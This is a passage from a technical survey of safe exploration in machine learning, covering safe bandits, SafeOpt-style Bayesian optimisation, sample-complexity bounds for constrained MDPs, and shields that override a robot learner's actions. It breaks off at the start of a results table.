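The simplest strategy is to show the current design until the company has enough in reserve to cover the worst losses an ordinary learning algorithm could cause, and only then experiment. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ (20 in the example), where $\mu_0$ is the current design's average revenue. Wu and colleagues' algorithm instead experiments whenever the budget allows and otherwise shows the current design. This only adds a term to the ordinary regret, and that term grows as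 $\alpha$ shrinks. Ordinary regret keeps growing with the number of visitors, so the added term matters less and less over a long run.

They also prove that an added term of this kind is unavoidable, even if the company must meet the revenue target only at the end of the run. This differs from the best-arm problems of the last section, where a rule that applies only at the end often shortens the search. Here every visitor counts towards the regret, so the company cannot recover a loss by being careful later.

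A limit on the running total lets good rounds offset bad ones. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a stricter rule, which every action must satisfy. For example, a power company that uses prices to manage demand must never overload the grid. The options form a continuous range, and both the losses and the safety rule depend on the same unknown numbers. The learner starts with random actions from a small range that it knows to be safe. Once it has a good estimate of those numbers, it chooses the most promising action among those that would be safe under every estimate it still considers plausible.

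The learner's regret depends on where the best safe action lies. If it lies strictly inside the limit, and the learner knows by how much, regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as without a safety rule. If the best action lies exactly on the limit, the bound on regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret would be 1,000 at the first rate and 10,000 at the second.

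The slower rate comes from a trade-off in the length of the random phase. If this phase lasts $T'$ rounds, the learner loses an amount proportional to $T'$ during it. Afterwards, the learner knows the limit to within about $1/\sqrt{T'}$ and has to stay that far below it, so it loses about $T/\sqrt{T'}$ over the rest of the run. The sum is smallest when $T'$ is about $T^{2/3}$. If the best action lies inside the limit, the second loss disappears once the estimate is good enough to prove that action safe, so a random phase of moderate length is enough.

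Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, report that a modified version of their algorithm closes this gap. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}\log T$ in the setting of Amani and colleagues, where the rewards and the safety rule are linear, the set of options is convex, and the learner knows an action safely inside the limit. This slower growth is plausible because a learner that keeps acting near the limit also keeps measuring it. If its error in estimating the limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, its losses over $T$ rounds add up to about $2\sqrt{T}$.

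Their main problem is easier because each action must earn at least a fixed fraction of what a known baseline action earns, so the best action always satisfies the rule. The learner only has to collect enough data to prove this. When it can't yet do so, it plays the baseline with a small random change, so it still learns something in these cautious rounds. The number of cautious rounds grows only as $\log T$, whereas the bound for an earlier algorithm grew as $\sqrt{T}$.

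### How SafeOpt widens the safe set

Engineers often have to tune a machine without a formula for how it will respond. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the tests so far and uses it to choose the next one. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every setting. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, adds the condition that every test must be safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the version in which a setting counts as safe if its performance is at least a threshold $h$.

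The engineer gives SafeOpt a safe seed, which is one or more settings known to be safe, and a number $L$ that limits how fast performance can change. The performance of two settings a distance $d$ apart differs by at most $L\,d$. SafeOpt then repeats four steps.

1. It computes a lower and an upper confidence bound for each setting $x$. These are $\ell_t(x) = m_t(x) - \beta_t s_t(x)$ and $u_t(x) = m_t(x) + \beta_t s_t(x)$, where $m_t$ is the model's prediction, $s_t$ its uncertainty, and $\beta_t$ a factor that makes the interval wide enough to contain the truth with high probability.
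2. It expands the safe set. A new setting $x'$ joins if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$. Even in the worst case, performance can't fall below the threshold between the two.
3. Within the safe set, it marks the settings that could still be the best and the settings whose test could prove a new setting safe.
4. It tests the marked setting with the widest confidence interval.

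In a one-dimensional example, a machine has a dial from 0 to 10, the threshold is 0, and $L$ is 1. Performance rises from 0 at setting 1 to 2 at setting 3, then falls to 0 at setting 5. Between 5 and 6 it is below the threshold. From 6 it rises, reaching 4 at setting 10. The seed is setting 2, and suppose the lower bound after each test is 0.1 below the true performance. The table lists only the tests that extend the safe set to higher settings.

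| Test at setting | True performance | Lower bound | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 to 4.9 |

The set grows quickly where performance is well above the threshold and very slowly near the limit. Its growth also depends heavily on $L$. If the engineer had cautiously set $L$ to 2, each test would prove only half as wide a range safe, and the algorithm would need six tests instead of two to reach 4.7.

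### Optima that no safe test can reach

In this example, SafeOpt settles on setting 3, with a performance of 2. It never finds setting 10, which is safe and twice as good, because the unsafe settings between 5 and 6 lie between it and the seed. More tests would not help. A test at 7 would do no harm, since performance there is 1, but SafeOpt can't test there because it has not proved any nearby setting safe, and it would need one to prove that 7 is safe.

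Researchers therefore guarantee less than the overall optimum. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) define a "safe optimum". They start from the seed and add every setting that the learner could prove safe if it knew the seed's safety value to within a small error, then repeat this step from each enlarged set without end. The safe optimum is the best setting in the resulting region, which is the largest the learner can reach. Their algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the value of this optimum, but they note that in general no algorithm can find the overall optimum without unsafe tests.

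Regret measured against the best setting the learner can safely reach excludes the loss from not reaching a better safe setting elsewhere, much as regret measured against the best allowed policy excludes the loss from the constraint itself.

How much efficiency the search loses depends on the seed. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune antennas in simulated mobile networks, where testing one setting on a real network can take up to a day. They warn that a small or badly placed seed requires extra tests or traps the search in a local optimum, so they borrow data from another antenna. Their program finds the antenna that responded most similarly when engineers adjusted a different parameter, such as beam width, and copies ten of its data points for the parameter being tuned, such as tilt.

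In one of their examples, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions, so the search could start on both sides of an unsafe gap. The method also found good settings earlier than the standard version of SafeOpt for several constraints. But the proof of safety depends partly on another antenna's behaviour. Where the two antennas differ, the program may treat an unsafe setting as safe. Castell Blasco and Bouton mention that a poorly matched antenna reduces the benefit, but it could also reduce safety, which matters more.

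### Expanding the safe set only where it helps

SafeOpt's third step marks settings that could enlarge the safe set even if the newly allowed settings would be useless. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, argue that such algorithms use many tests to expand the safe set for its own sake. In one of their examples, StageOpt, a relative of SafeOpt, concentrates its tests near the safety limit even though the best setting is already known to be safe.

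Their method, GoOSE, adds safety checks to an ordinary optimiser that ignores safety. It keeps a set of settings it has proved safe and a larger set that also includes settings that might still be safe. The optimiser proposes the setting it ranks highest in the larger set. If GoOSE has already proved that setting safe, it runs the test. Otherwise, it tests safe settings that could help to prove the proposed one safe, and rejects the proposal once it can show that no proof is possible at the required accuracy. The optimiser then proposes another setting. In the dial example, GoOSE would test 4.7 only if the optimiser proposed a setting outside the safe set.

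GoOSE's worst-case guarantee is as good as those of the earlier methods. In simulations with randomly generated functions, it approached the safe optimum faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt, and the difference was larger with two parameters than with one. A two-dimensional region has a much longer boundary, so there are more places where testing is useless.

These experiments favour GoOSE, though, because Turchetta and colleagues used the same function for performance and safety. The best setting is therefore the one farthest above the safety threshold, where expanding the safe set helps least. If the best setting lies on the limit, as it often does when the goal is speed or strength, the learner has to find that part of the limit anyway, so GoOSE should save less.

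They also compared methods for finding a safe route across a map with unknown hazards. The baseline was the method from the rover experiment described earlier, which maps everything it can safely reach without regard to a goal. On 800 artificial maps, the baseline needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. The table shows the results on real terrain data from Mars as percentages of the baseline's values. Like GoOSE, SEO heads for a goal, but it isn't guaranteed to find a safe route if one exists.

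| Method | Measurements before the first safe route | Cost of the moves made while exploring | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE took the fewest measurements, but SEO required far less driving, though much more computation. Turchetta and colleagues say that GoOSE could also account for travel, for example by giving distant places lower priority.

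Another way to save tests is to accept a small chance of an unsafe one. Constrained Bayesian optimisation scores each setting by its expected improvement multiplied by the probability that it is safe, so it can choose a very promising setting that might be unsafe. Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, compared this method with SafeOpt on a simulated grinding machine. Each algorithm tuned two controller parameters, starting with 15 measurements and running for 50 more. A setting was unsafe if the machine overshot its target by too much.

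| Method | Final cost, in units of $10^{-4}$ | Computing time | Unsafe tests (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Bayesian optimisation | 1.50 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeOpt, fitted to the data | 1.55 | 2.3 | 5 |
| SafeOpt, cautious version | 1.59 | 2.3 | 0 |

The method without a safety guarantee made fewer unsafe tests than the first version of SafeOpt. Khosravi and colleagues explain that the best setting was far from the limit, while SafeOpt deliberately tests near the limit to expand the safe set. The cautious version of SafeOpt reduced the median number of unsafe tests to zero but converged more slowly. The differences in final cost are small, and the cautious version's results varied so much that its disadvantage is uncertain. The differences in computing time and unsafe tests are clearer.

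On the real machine, they first located the limit by raising each setting until the vibration became too strong, which took 26 of the 46 experiments. Training the model took another 15, and the optimisation itself took only 5. An engineer who knew the limit in advance could have skipped most of the first 26, but would have needed another way to find it.

### Doubts about the guarantees

The unsafe tests in the grinding simulation reflect a wider problem. SafeOpt is safe only if its confidence intervals contain the true values, which depends on the factor $\beta_t$. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the theoretical values of $\beta_t$ are often so large that the algorithm can't expand the safe set at all. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced them with a rule of thumb, such as $\beta_t = 2$. GoOSE's experiments used $\beta_t = 3$. No theorem supports these numbers,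 so the safety guarantee doesn't apply.

To test whether this matters in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, starting each run from a random safe setting. They used a limit on the rate of change calculated from the function itself.

| How SafeOpt set $\beta_t$ | Runs with an unsafe test, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2,862 |
| From theory, with the correct norm | 0 |
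| From theory, with a norm a quarter of the true value | 1,338 |

The norm in the second and third rows measures how complicated the unknown function is, roughly how sharply it bends. The theory needs an upper limit on it before the first test. With the correct value, the algorithm stayed within its guaranteed limit of 1% unsafe runs, but with an understated value it exceeded that limit by a factor of 13. Overstating the norm makes the intervals so wide that the search gets stuck near the seed.

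Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers have no reliable way to obtain this norm from what they know about a machine. Engineers can't tune it by trial and error either, because the algorithm is supposed to prevent unsafe trials. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that, in control engineering, nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this norm.

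Their alternative, LoSBO, separates the search from the proof of safety. It adds a setting $x'$ to the safe set only if a measurement $y$ at some setting $x$ satisfies

$$y - E - L\,d(x, x') \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The Gaussian process still chooses the tests but has no say in which settings are safe, so an engineer can adjust $\beta_t$ freely to speed up the search. If $E$ and $L$ are correct, LoSBO never makes an unsafe test. In their simulations, it also performed better than the provably safe version of SafeOpt on several kinds of function.

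LoSBO has not been proven to explore the whole reachable region, and it still needs $L$. An engineer can sometimes derive $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation, which isn't possible for the norm. But estimating $L$ from tests on the machine would be circular, since those tests already have to be safe. If the engineer's value is too low, LoSBO too can run unsafe tests, and if it is too high, the safe set grows slowly, as in the dial example.

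These results also make it harder to say how much safety slows a search. An implementation with $\beta_t = 2$ may expand its safe set quickly because it takes risks that its users believe they have excluded. Part of the reported efficiency of safe methods may come from these risks. A fair comparison requires algorithms that violate the safety limit equally often, and the published experiments rarely allow it.

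### Forbidden candidates as stepping stones

Some searches can tolerate violations of the safety limit. Fiedler and colleagues mention robots for which a crash is merely a failed experiment. A few crashes may then be acceptable because they allow bolder exploration, which can lead to a better final policy. SafeOpt isn't a good choice in such cases, and an algorithm that allows occasional crashes and learns from them is more suitable.

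In the dial example, suppose the engineer has a simulator, so that an unsafe test harms nobody and only the final setting must be safe. The search can then test settings between 5 and 6, find that performance starts to rise again at 5.5, and follow the slope up to setting 10. It reaches a better setting that satisfies the same safety constraint because it may test unsafe settings along the way.

The same reasoning applies to evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly makes small random changes to its best candidates and keeps the improved ones. If the program deletes every forbidden candidate immediately, it has to cross the gap in a single change. When changes have a standard deviation of 0.25, only about 3 in 100,000 move a candidate from 5 to 6 or beyond. If the program instead keeps a few forbidden candidates and continues to change them, a line of descendants typically drifts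 that far in about 16 generations.

The program would have to reserve places for these forbidden candidates, because they score lower than the candidates around setting 3 and would otherwise lose every comparison. Each reserved place leaves one fewer for improving the allowed candidates. Reserving places is worthwhile if a better region lies on the other side of the gap, but the program can't determine this beforehand. In a search without such a gap, the forbidden candidates would only use up tests.

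## What it costs to forbid every violation

Each test of a dial setting or a drug dose is independent of the others, but each move a reinforcement learner makes changes which moves it can make next. The learner has to find out where its moves lead before it can tell how much reward a policy earns or how often the policy breaks the rule. If violations during practice do no harm and only the final policy has to obey the limit on violations, the amount of practice needed depends heavily on whether that policy may exceed the limit slightly.

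Liu and colleagues prove the sharpest bounds so far. Their learner faces a CMDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost between 0 and 1, so neither total can exceed $H$. With high probability, the final policy must earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward that the constraint allows. The learner then needs about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes (relaxed)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{episodes (strict)}.$$

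$\varepsilon$ is also the margin by which a relaxed solution may exceed the limit, and $\zeta$ is the slack, or how far the safest policy is below the limit. Both formulas omit constants and logarithms.

Relaxed feasibility, which tolerates small violations, takes as many episodes in the worst case as learning with no constraint, apart from the omitted factors. Strict feasibility multiplies that number by $H^2/\zeta^2$. The table shows this for 20-step episodes with 100 states, 4 actions and $\varepsilon = 1$, where relaxed feasibility takes 3.2 million episodes whatever the slack.

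| Slack | Strict episodes ÷ relaxed episodes | Episodes for strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12.8 million |
| 5 | 16 | 51.2 million |
| 1 | 400 | 1.28 billion |

The ratios are more informative than the totals, because the omitted constants are probably large.

### How researchers narrowed the bounds

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues proved an early bound for relaxed feasibility with $d$ separate cost limits. Their learner has a simulator in which it can try any move in any state, and it needs

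$$\frac{256\,S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{12(d+2)SAH}{\delta}$$

simulated moves, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The number of limits appears only inside the logarithm. With the 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps of the last example and $\delta = 0.1$, going from one limit to a hundred raises the total by only 24%.

The weak point of this bound is the factor $S^2$, because the best bounds for unconstrained problems contain only $S$. In an unconstrained problem, the best policy is also the best way to continue from every state, and proofs use this property to work backwards from the end of the episode. A cost limit breaks this property, since a robot that takes a risk in one place may have to be cautious elsewhere to stay within the limit. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues therefore had to show that the learner's estimates are accurate for every possible policy at once,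 which takes more data.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, removed the extra factor and showed that strict feasibility is inherently harder. They also assume a simulator. Their problems have no fixed length and discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of $H$. For strict feasibility, they prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

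The lower bound comes from a family of problems that differ only in the effect of one action in one state. In each problem, the learner passes through a tree of junctions to one of many states. To find the best policy, it has to test every action in every state precisely enough to detect the difference, which requires a precision of about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, compared with $\varepsilon$ under relaxed feasibility.

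Liu and colleagues studied learning without a simulator, where the learner has to travel to a state before it can try anything there. Their bounds show that this doesn't make learning harder. The lower bound for learning with a simulator also applies without one, because a learner with a simulator can generate whole episodes and so imitate any learner that lacks one.

### The primal-dual method, step by step

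Both papers use a primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the policy (the primal variable) and adjusting a price on cost (the dual variable). The learner looks for the policy and the price $\lambda$ that solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\ \hat V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(\hat V_c^\pi - b').$$

The hats mean that the learner calculates reward and cost from its estimated model of the environment. The planning limit $b'$ differs slightly from the true limit $b$. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the learner repeats these steps:

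1. It estimates from its records where each move leads. It updates the estimates only when the number of times it has tried some move in some state, at a given step of the episode, has doubled.
2. It adds a bonus to the reward of moves it has rarely tried and subtracts one from their cost, which gives it a reason to explore them.
3. It starts with a price of 0 and finds the policy with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. At a fixed price this is an ordinary planning problem without a constraint.
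4. If that policy's estimated cost is above $b'$, the learner raises the price, and if it is below, the learner lowers it. The new price is $\lambda + \eta(\hat V_c - b')$, rounded to the nearest value on a grid, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times, mixes the resulting policies in equal parts, and uses the mixture for one episode.

The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all the episodes.

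The maze shows why the price settles at the right level. The ledge leads to 0.05 falls per run, 0.03 above the budget of 0.02, and the long route leads to none, 0.02 below the budget. With a step size of 1,000, the price rises by 30 points each time the planner picks the ledge and drops by 20 each time it picks the long route. The planner picks the ledge while the price is below 300 points per fall, so the price climbs to about 300 and then hovers there. For the rises and drops to balance, the planner must pick the ledge twice for every three times it picks the long route, or 40% of the time, which is the best policy under this budget.

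The first few policies, from before the price reached 300, all take the ledge, so the planner needs many repetitions to dilute them. The number of repetitions in the proof grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^4$ under relaxed feasibility and as $H^6/(\zeta^4\varepsilon^2)$ under strict feasibility. With $H = 20$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a slack of 1, that is 160,000 planning problems under relaxed feasibility and 64 million under strict feasibility, again without constants. Solving them takes computing time but no episodes.

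The method also removes the extra factor of $S$. Each planning problem is unconstrained, so Vaswani and colleagues could reuse the sharper proofs for such problems. The grid contains finitely many Lagrange multipliers, so the proof has to cover only that many planning problems rather than every policy.

### Why strict feasibility needs a tighter planning limit

A learner that plans up to the true limit will often exceed it slightly, because its cost estimates contain errors. The bonus in step 2 makes this worse because it is designed to understate the cost of unfamiliar moves. Under strict feasibility, the learner therefore plans with a tighter limit, $b' = b - \Delta$, and the margin $\Delta$ absorbs the errors.

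The margin reduces the reward. To see by how much, take the best allowed policy and the safest policy, whose expected cost is $b - \zeta$. A mixture that uses the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes has an expected cost of at most

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\Big)\,b + \frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,(b - \zeta) = b - \Delta,$$

so it obeys the tighter limit. It loses at most $H$ in each episode that uses the safest policy, or $H\Delta/\zeta$ on average. Liu and colleagues keep this loss to half of $\varepsilon$ by setting $\Delta = \varepsilon\zeta/(2H)$.

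With $H = 20$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a slack of 1, the margin is 0.025, so the learner must estimate the cost of its policy to within about 0.025. Under relaxed feasibility, an error of 0.5 would be small enough. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so making it 20 times smaller takes 400 times as many episodes. The last row of the table shows this case.

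Relaxed feasibility uses a margin in the other direction, $b' = b + \varepsilon/2$. This gives the planner a slack of at least $\varepsilon/2$, even if the true slack $\zeta$ is almost zero. The added slack keeps the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint from growing without limit, so $\zeta$ does not appear in the relaxed bound.

### Why little slack means many samples

Vaswani and colleagues explain the role of the slack $\zeta$ with two options. The first earns 20 points and exceeds the cost limit by $\zeta$, while the second earns nothing and stays $\zeta$ below it. The best allowed policy uses each half the time and earns 10 points. If the learner overestimates the cost of the second option by 0.1 and gets everything else right, it uses that option more often than it has to, in a share $\zeta/(2\zeta - 0.1)$ of cases. It loses 0.05 points when the slack is 10 and 0.53 when the slack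 is 1.

If the learner underestimates the cost by 0.1 instead, it exceeds the limit by about 0.05 at either slack. Relaxed feasibility allows this but strict feasibility doesn't, so the learner has to lean towards caution. Caution loses more reward when there is little slack, because each unit reduction in cost requires a larger shift towards the safe option. With a tenth of the slack, the learner needs an error ten times smaller to lose the same reward, which takes a hundred times as many samples.

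The factor $H/\zeta$ is the worst case, in which the best policy earns the maximum and the safest policy earns nothing. A step in the proof by Vaswani and colleagues depends on the difference in reward between the best policy and the safest one, divided by the slack. In the maze, the best policy under the budget earns 76 points and the long route earns 70, so this ratio is $6/0.02 = 300$ points per fall. If the long route earned nothing, the best policy would earn 34 points and the ratio would be 1,700. By the same reasoning as before, that problem would need about 32 times as many samples for the same error in reward. A safe fallback that performs almost as well as the best policy can therefore make up for a tight limit.

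### Tasks without an end, and several limits at once

Some agents run indefinitely without starting over, such as a network of wireless sensors that has to keep sending data while its average power use stays below a limit. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study such problems with a simulator. Their learner needs about $SA(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ samples under relaxed feasibility and $SA(B+H)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ under strict feasibility. $H$ is now an upper bound on how much the starting state can affect an agent's total reward or cost, and $B$ is an upper bound on the average time before the agent settles into the states it will keep revisiting.

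The slack $\zeta$ here is a per-step average between 0 and 1, so strict feasibility multiplies the samples by $1/\zeta^2$. A slack of 0.5 gives a factor of 4, and a slack of 0.05 gives 400. Over a 20-step episode, these correspond to total slacks of 10 and 1. Wei and colleagues also prove that the factor $1/\zeta^2$ is unavoidable, although the part of their lower bound that involves $B$ covers only learners that sample every action in every state equally often. Their upper bounds assume a condition on how much rewards and costs vary over time.

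The evidence is less settled when there are several limits. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the method of Vaswani and colleagues to $d$ limits, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. The bound grows in proportion to $d$ under relaxed feasibility and to $d^3$ under strict feasibility, so ten limits multiply it by 10 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second. The factor $d$ arises because the proof must cover every combination of multipliers on the grid, and the logarithm of the number of combinations grows in proportion to $d$.

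HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues found only logarithmic growth, but their bound contains $S^2$. With 100 states and ten limits, $S^2$ is 10,000 and $dS$ is 1,000, so the newer relaxed bound is lower. Both are upper bounds, and a better proof might remove the factor $d^3$.

### What the bounds leave out

These results describe the worst case for a table of states, where the learner has to collect separate data on every action in every state. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for such a table. Liu and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave for future work larger problems in which a learner generalises from one state to similar ones.

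HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues ran small experiments on grids of 9 and 25 cells. One learner sampled every move in every cell equally often, and the other learned by moving around the grid. Both reached the best reward, but the second did consistently better with fewer samples, an advantage that a worst-case bound can't show. This was probably because it spent most of its time in the cells that mattered.

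The algorithm for strict feasibility also requires the slack as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 with about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra samples. This is fewer than the main search needs, but the number also grows quickly as the slack shrinks.

Strict feasibility still limits only an average, like any CMDP constraint. In Liu and colleagues' method, the final policy is a mixture of all the policies from training, including the early ones. The mixture's expected cost stays within the limit, but an engineer who picked one of those policies at random and kept using it might consistently exceed the limit.

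### Violations while the agent learns

An agent can violate the safety limit during training even if its final policy is safe. For the training episodes, Liu and colleagues bound only the net excess over the limit, so episodes below the limit offset those above it. Under relaxed feasibility this excess can reach $\varepsilon$ per episode, so in the example with 3.2 million episodes the net excess could total 3.2 million units of cost.

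Under strict feasibility, the bound on the net excess after $k$ episodes is roughly $\sqrt{SAH^3k} - k\Delta$, apart from constants, logarithms and planning errors. The bound peaks a quarter of the way through training and returns to zero at the end.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, require every policy that the agent tries on the real task to obey the limit. Earlier methods that meet this standard have much weaker bounds. For one of them, Liu and colleagues quote a regret bound equivalent to about $S^2AH^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes if the agent starts from the safest policy. That is $SH$ times the strict bound, or 2,000 times in the example with 100 states and 20 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra terms to loose steps in the proof, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from staying safe throughout.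 Another method avoids modelling the environment, but the number of samples it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the permitted error takes 64 times as many.

Ni and Kamgarpour reduce the number of real-world samples needed by moving most of the learning into a simulator. The agent first practises on many simulated tasks of the same family, such as robot hands with different amounts of friction, where it may break the safety rules. It keeps a set of distinct tasks and learns a near-best policy for each, plus one fallback policy that is safe, with some margin, on all of them. On the real task, it starts with the fallback and gradually mixes in more of the policy that suits the task.

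Suppose the agent in the maze never falls when it uses its fallback, but might fall in up to 20% of runs on a promising new route. Under a budget of 0.02 falls per run, it can safely use the new route in 10% of runs. Once it has learned from those runs that it falls at most 5% of the time on that route, it can raise the share to 40%. The further the fallback's fall rate is below the budget, the faster the agent can start to learn about other routes.

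The number of samples needed on the real task grows as $C(\mathcal{D})/\varepsilon^2$, where $C(\mathcal{D})$ measures how varied the family of tasks is. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound. If the family is small or most of its tasks are similar, $C(\mathcal{D})$ can be far smaller than the number of states and actions, so the agent can learn safely on the real task with fewer samples than an unconstrained learner would need from scratch. The agent also needs simulated samples, but these are usually easy to generate.

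In a grid world with randomly drawn tasks, their method stayed safe and learned more efficiently than the constrained methods they compared it with. The safety guarantee requires a policy that is safe on every task in the family, and some families have no such policy. It also assumes that the real task comes from the same family as the simulated ones. If the real floor is more slippery than any in the simulator, the fallback itself may be unsafe.

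## Overriding an agent's choice while it learns

When a gate gives the robot a list of allowed moves, the training data contain only moves the robot chose. Many other gates let the robot pick a move and then replace it if it is unsafe, so the data can contain moves the robot did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues call this kind of gate a post-posed shield. It needs no access to the learner, so an engineer can attach it even to an agent that has finished training. During training, though, someone has to decide what the robot should learn from an overridden step.

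### One overridden step

Suppose the maze robot stands just west of a pit. For each move, it keeps an estimate of the points it will collect before the exit, and the estimates for east and north are both 50. The robot proposes east, but the gate sends it north. It loses 1 point for the step and arrives in a cell that it values at 60, so the step was worth 59. If the robot moves its estimate halfway towards the result, the estimate for north rises to 54.5.

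Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the estimate for east, the move the robot proposed. The robot can assign that move a penalty, here a loss of 100 points, or the same reward as the substitute move.

| Credit for the proposed move | New estimate for east | New estimate for north | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 5 | 54.5 | north |
| Substitute's reward | 54.5 | 54.5 | either one |

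A robot punished for proposing east learns to avoid it without ever falling, whereas a robot given the substitute's reward learns that east is as good as north, because the gate sends it north either way. This does no harm while the gate is on, but without the gate the second robot would walk into the pit about half the time. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the gate on after training in both cases, because punishment doesn't guarantee a safe final policy either. The robot may never have proposed the fatal move in some rarely visited cell, and so never been punished for it.

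Punishment can also make the final policy worse. In one of their grid worlds, a robot had to visit two regions in order while another robot circled between them. Some learners proposed one move at a time, while others ranked three moves and the gate took the first safe one. Only the learner that ranked three moves and received no punishment found the best path. The effect could be larger with a neural network, because punishing a move in one cell can lower that move's score in cells where it is safe, just as failed climbs lowered the score for climbing.

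A theoretical argument for giving the proposed move the substitute's reward is that the convergence guarantee for lists of allowed moves still holds. If the gate replaces "east" with "north" in some cell, then "east" simply means "north" there to the learner. The guarantee requires the gate to choose substitutes by a rule that doesn't change over time, so it doesn't cover a gate that is still learning.

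### How recorded substitutes bias the updates

Many robots learn by a policy-gradient method, such as the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. These updates are correct only if the recorded actions came from the policy being trained.

Suppose a walking robot is leaning over, and its policy is to step forward 90% of the time and back 10%. When the robot records a step back, the update changes the score for "back" by 0.9 times the surprise, which is the result minus the expected result. When it records a step forward, the update changes the same score by −0.1 times the surprise. If both steps lead to the same result, these changes cancel on average, because $0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0$.

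Now suppose that a recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leans this far, and always steps back. The data contain only steps back, so errors in the robot's forecast don't cancel out. If the forecast for this situation is 5 points too high, every takeover lowers the score for "back" in proportion to $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The robot learns to avoid stepping back, even though that move keeps it from falling.

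Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, prove that the learner can remove this bias by leaving the takeover steps out of part of the update. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the robot's policy and $r(\tau)$ the total reward of a run $\tau$ that lasts $T$ steps. The correct direction for the update is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(\tau)\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T) \,\big],$$

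where $J$ is the average reward that the robot and the controller earn together. At each step in the safe region, where the robot acts for itself, $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability that its policy gave to the action it chose. At each takeover step, $g_t$ is zero. The probability of a run is a product of the robot's choices, the controller's choices and the responses of the environment. Only the robot's choices depend on $\theta$, so the other factors disappear when we take the derivative of the logarithm.

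The takeover steps still count towards $r(\tau)$, so the robot bears the consequences of leaving the safe region. It earns nothing during a takeover, and each step of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 1%. On one of the simulated robots, takeovers lasted 159 steps on average, which reduces the value of later rewards to about 20% of what it would have been without the delay. This gives the robot a strong reason to stay upright without an explicit penalty for takeovers.

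Importance sampling is the usual correction for data from another policy. It weights each action by the robot's probability of choosing it divided by the controller's. This fails here because a controller that always picks the same action in a given state has no probability density to divide by. Even with a controller that has a density, a version with capped weights lost 40% of the reward on one robot.

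The theorem covers only gates that take over based on the robot's state. Whether the maze's gate takes over also depends on the proposed move, so the chance of an override depends on the robot's policy and the proof doesn't apply. For that kind of gate, the unbiased choice is to credit the proposed move with the reward from the substitute move, as long as the gate stays on.

### What each part of SafeExplorer contributes

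Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten runs each. For each robot, they first trained a recovery controller only to make the robot stand up and stay stable. The safe region began as a small range of heights and tilts around the upright position and grew during training.

| Robot | Falls with PPO alone | Falls with SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|
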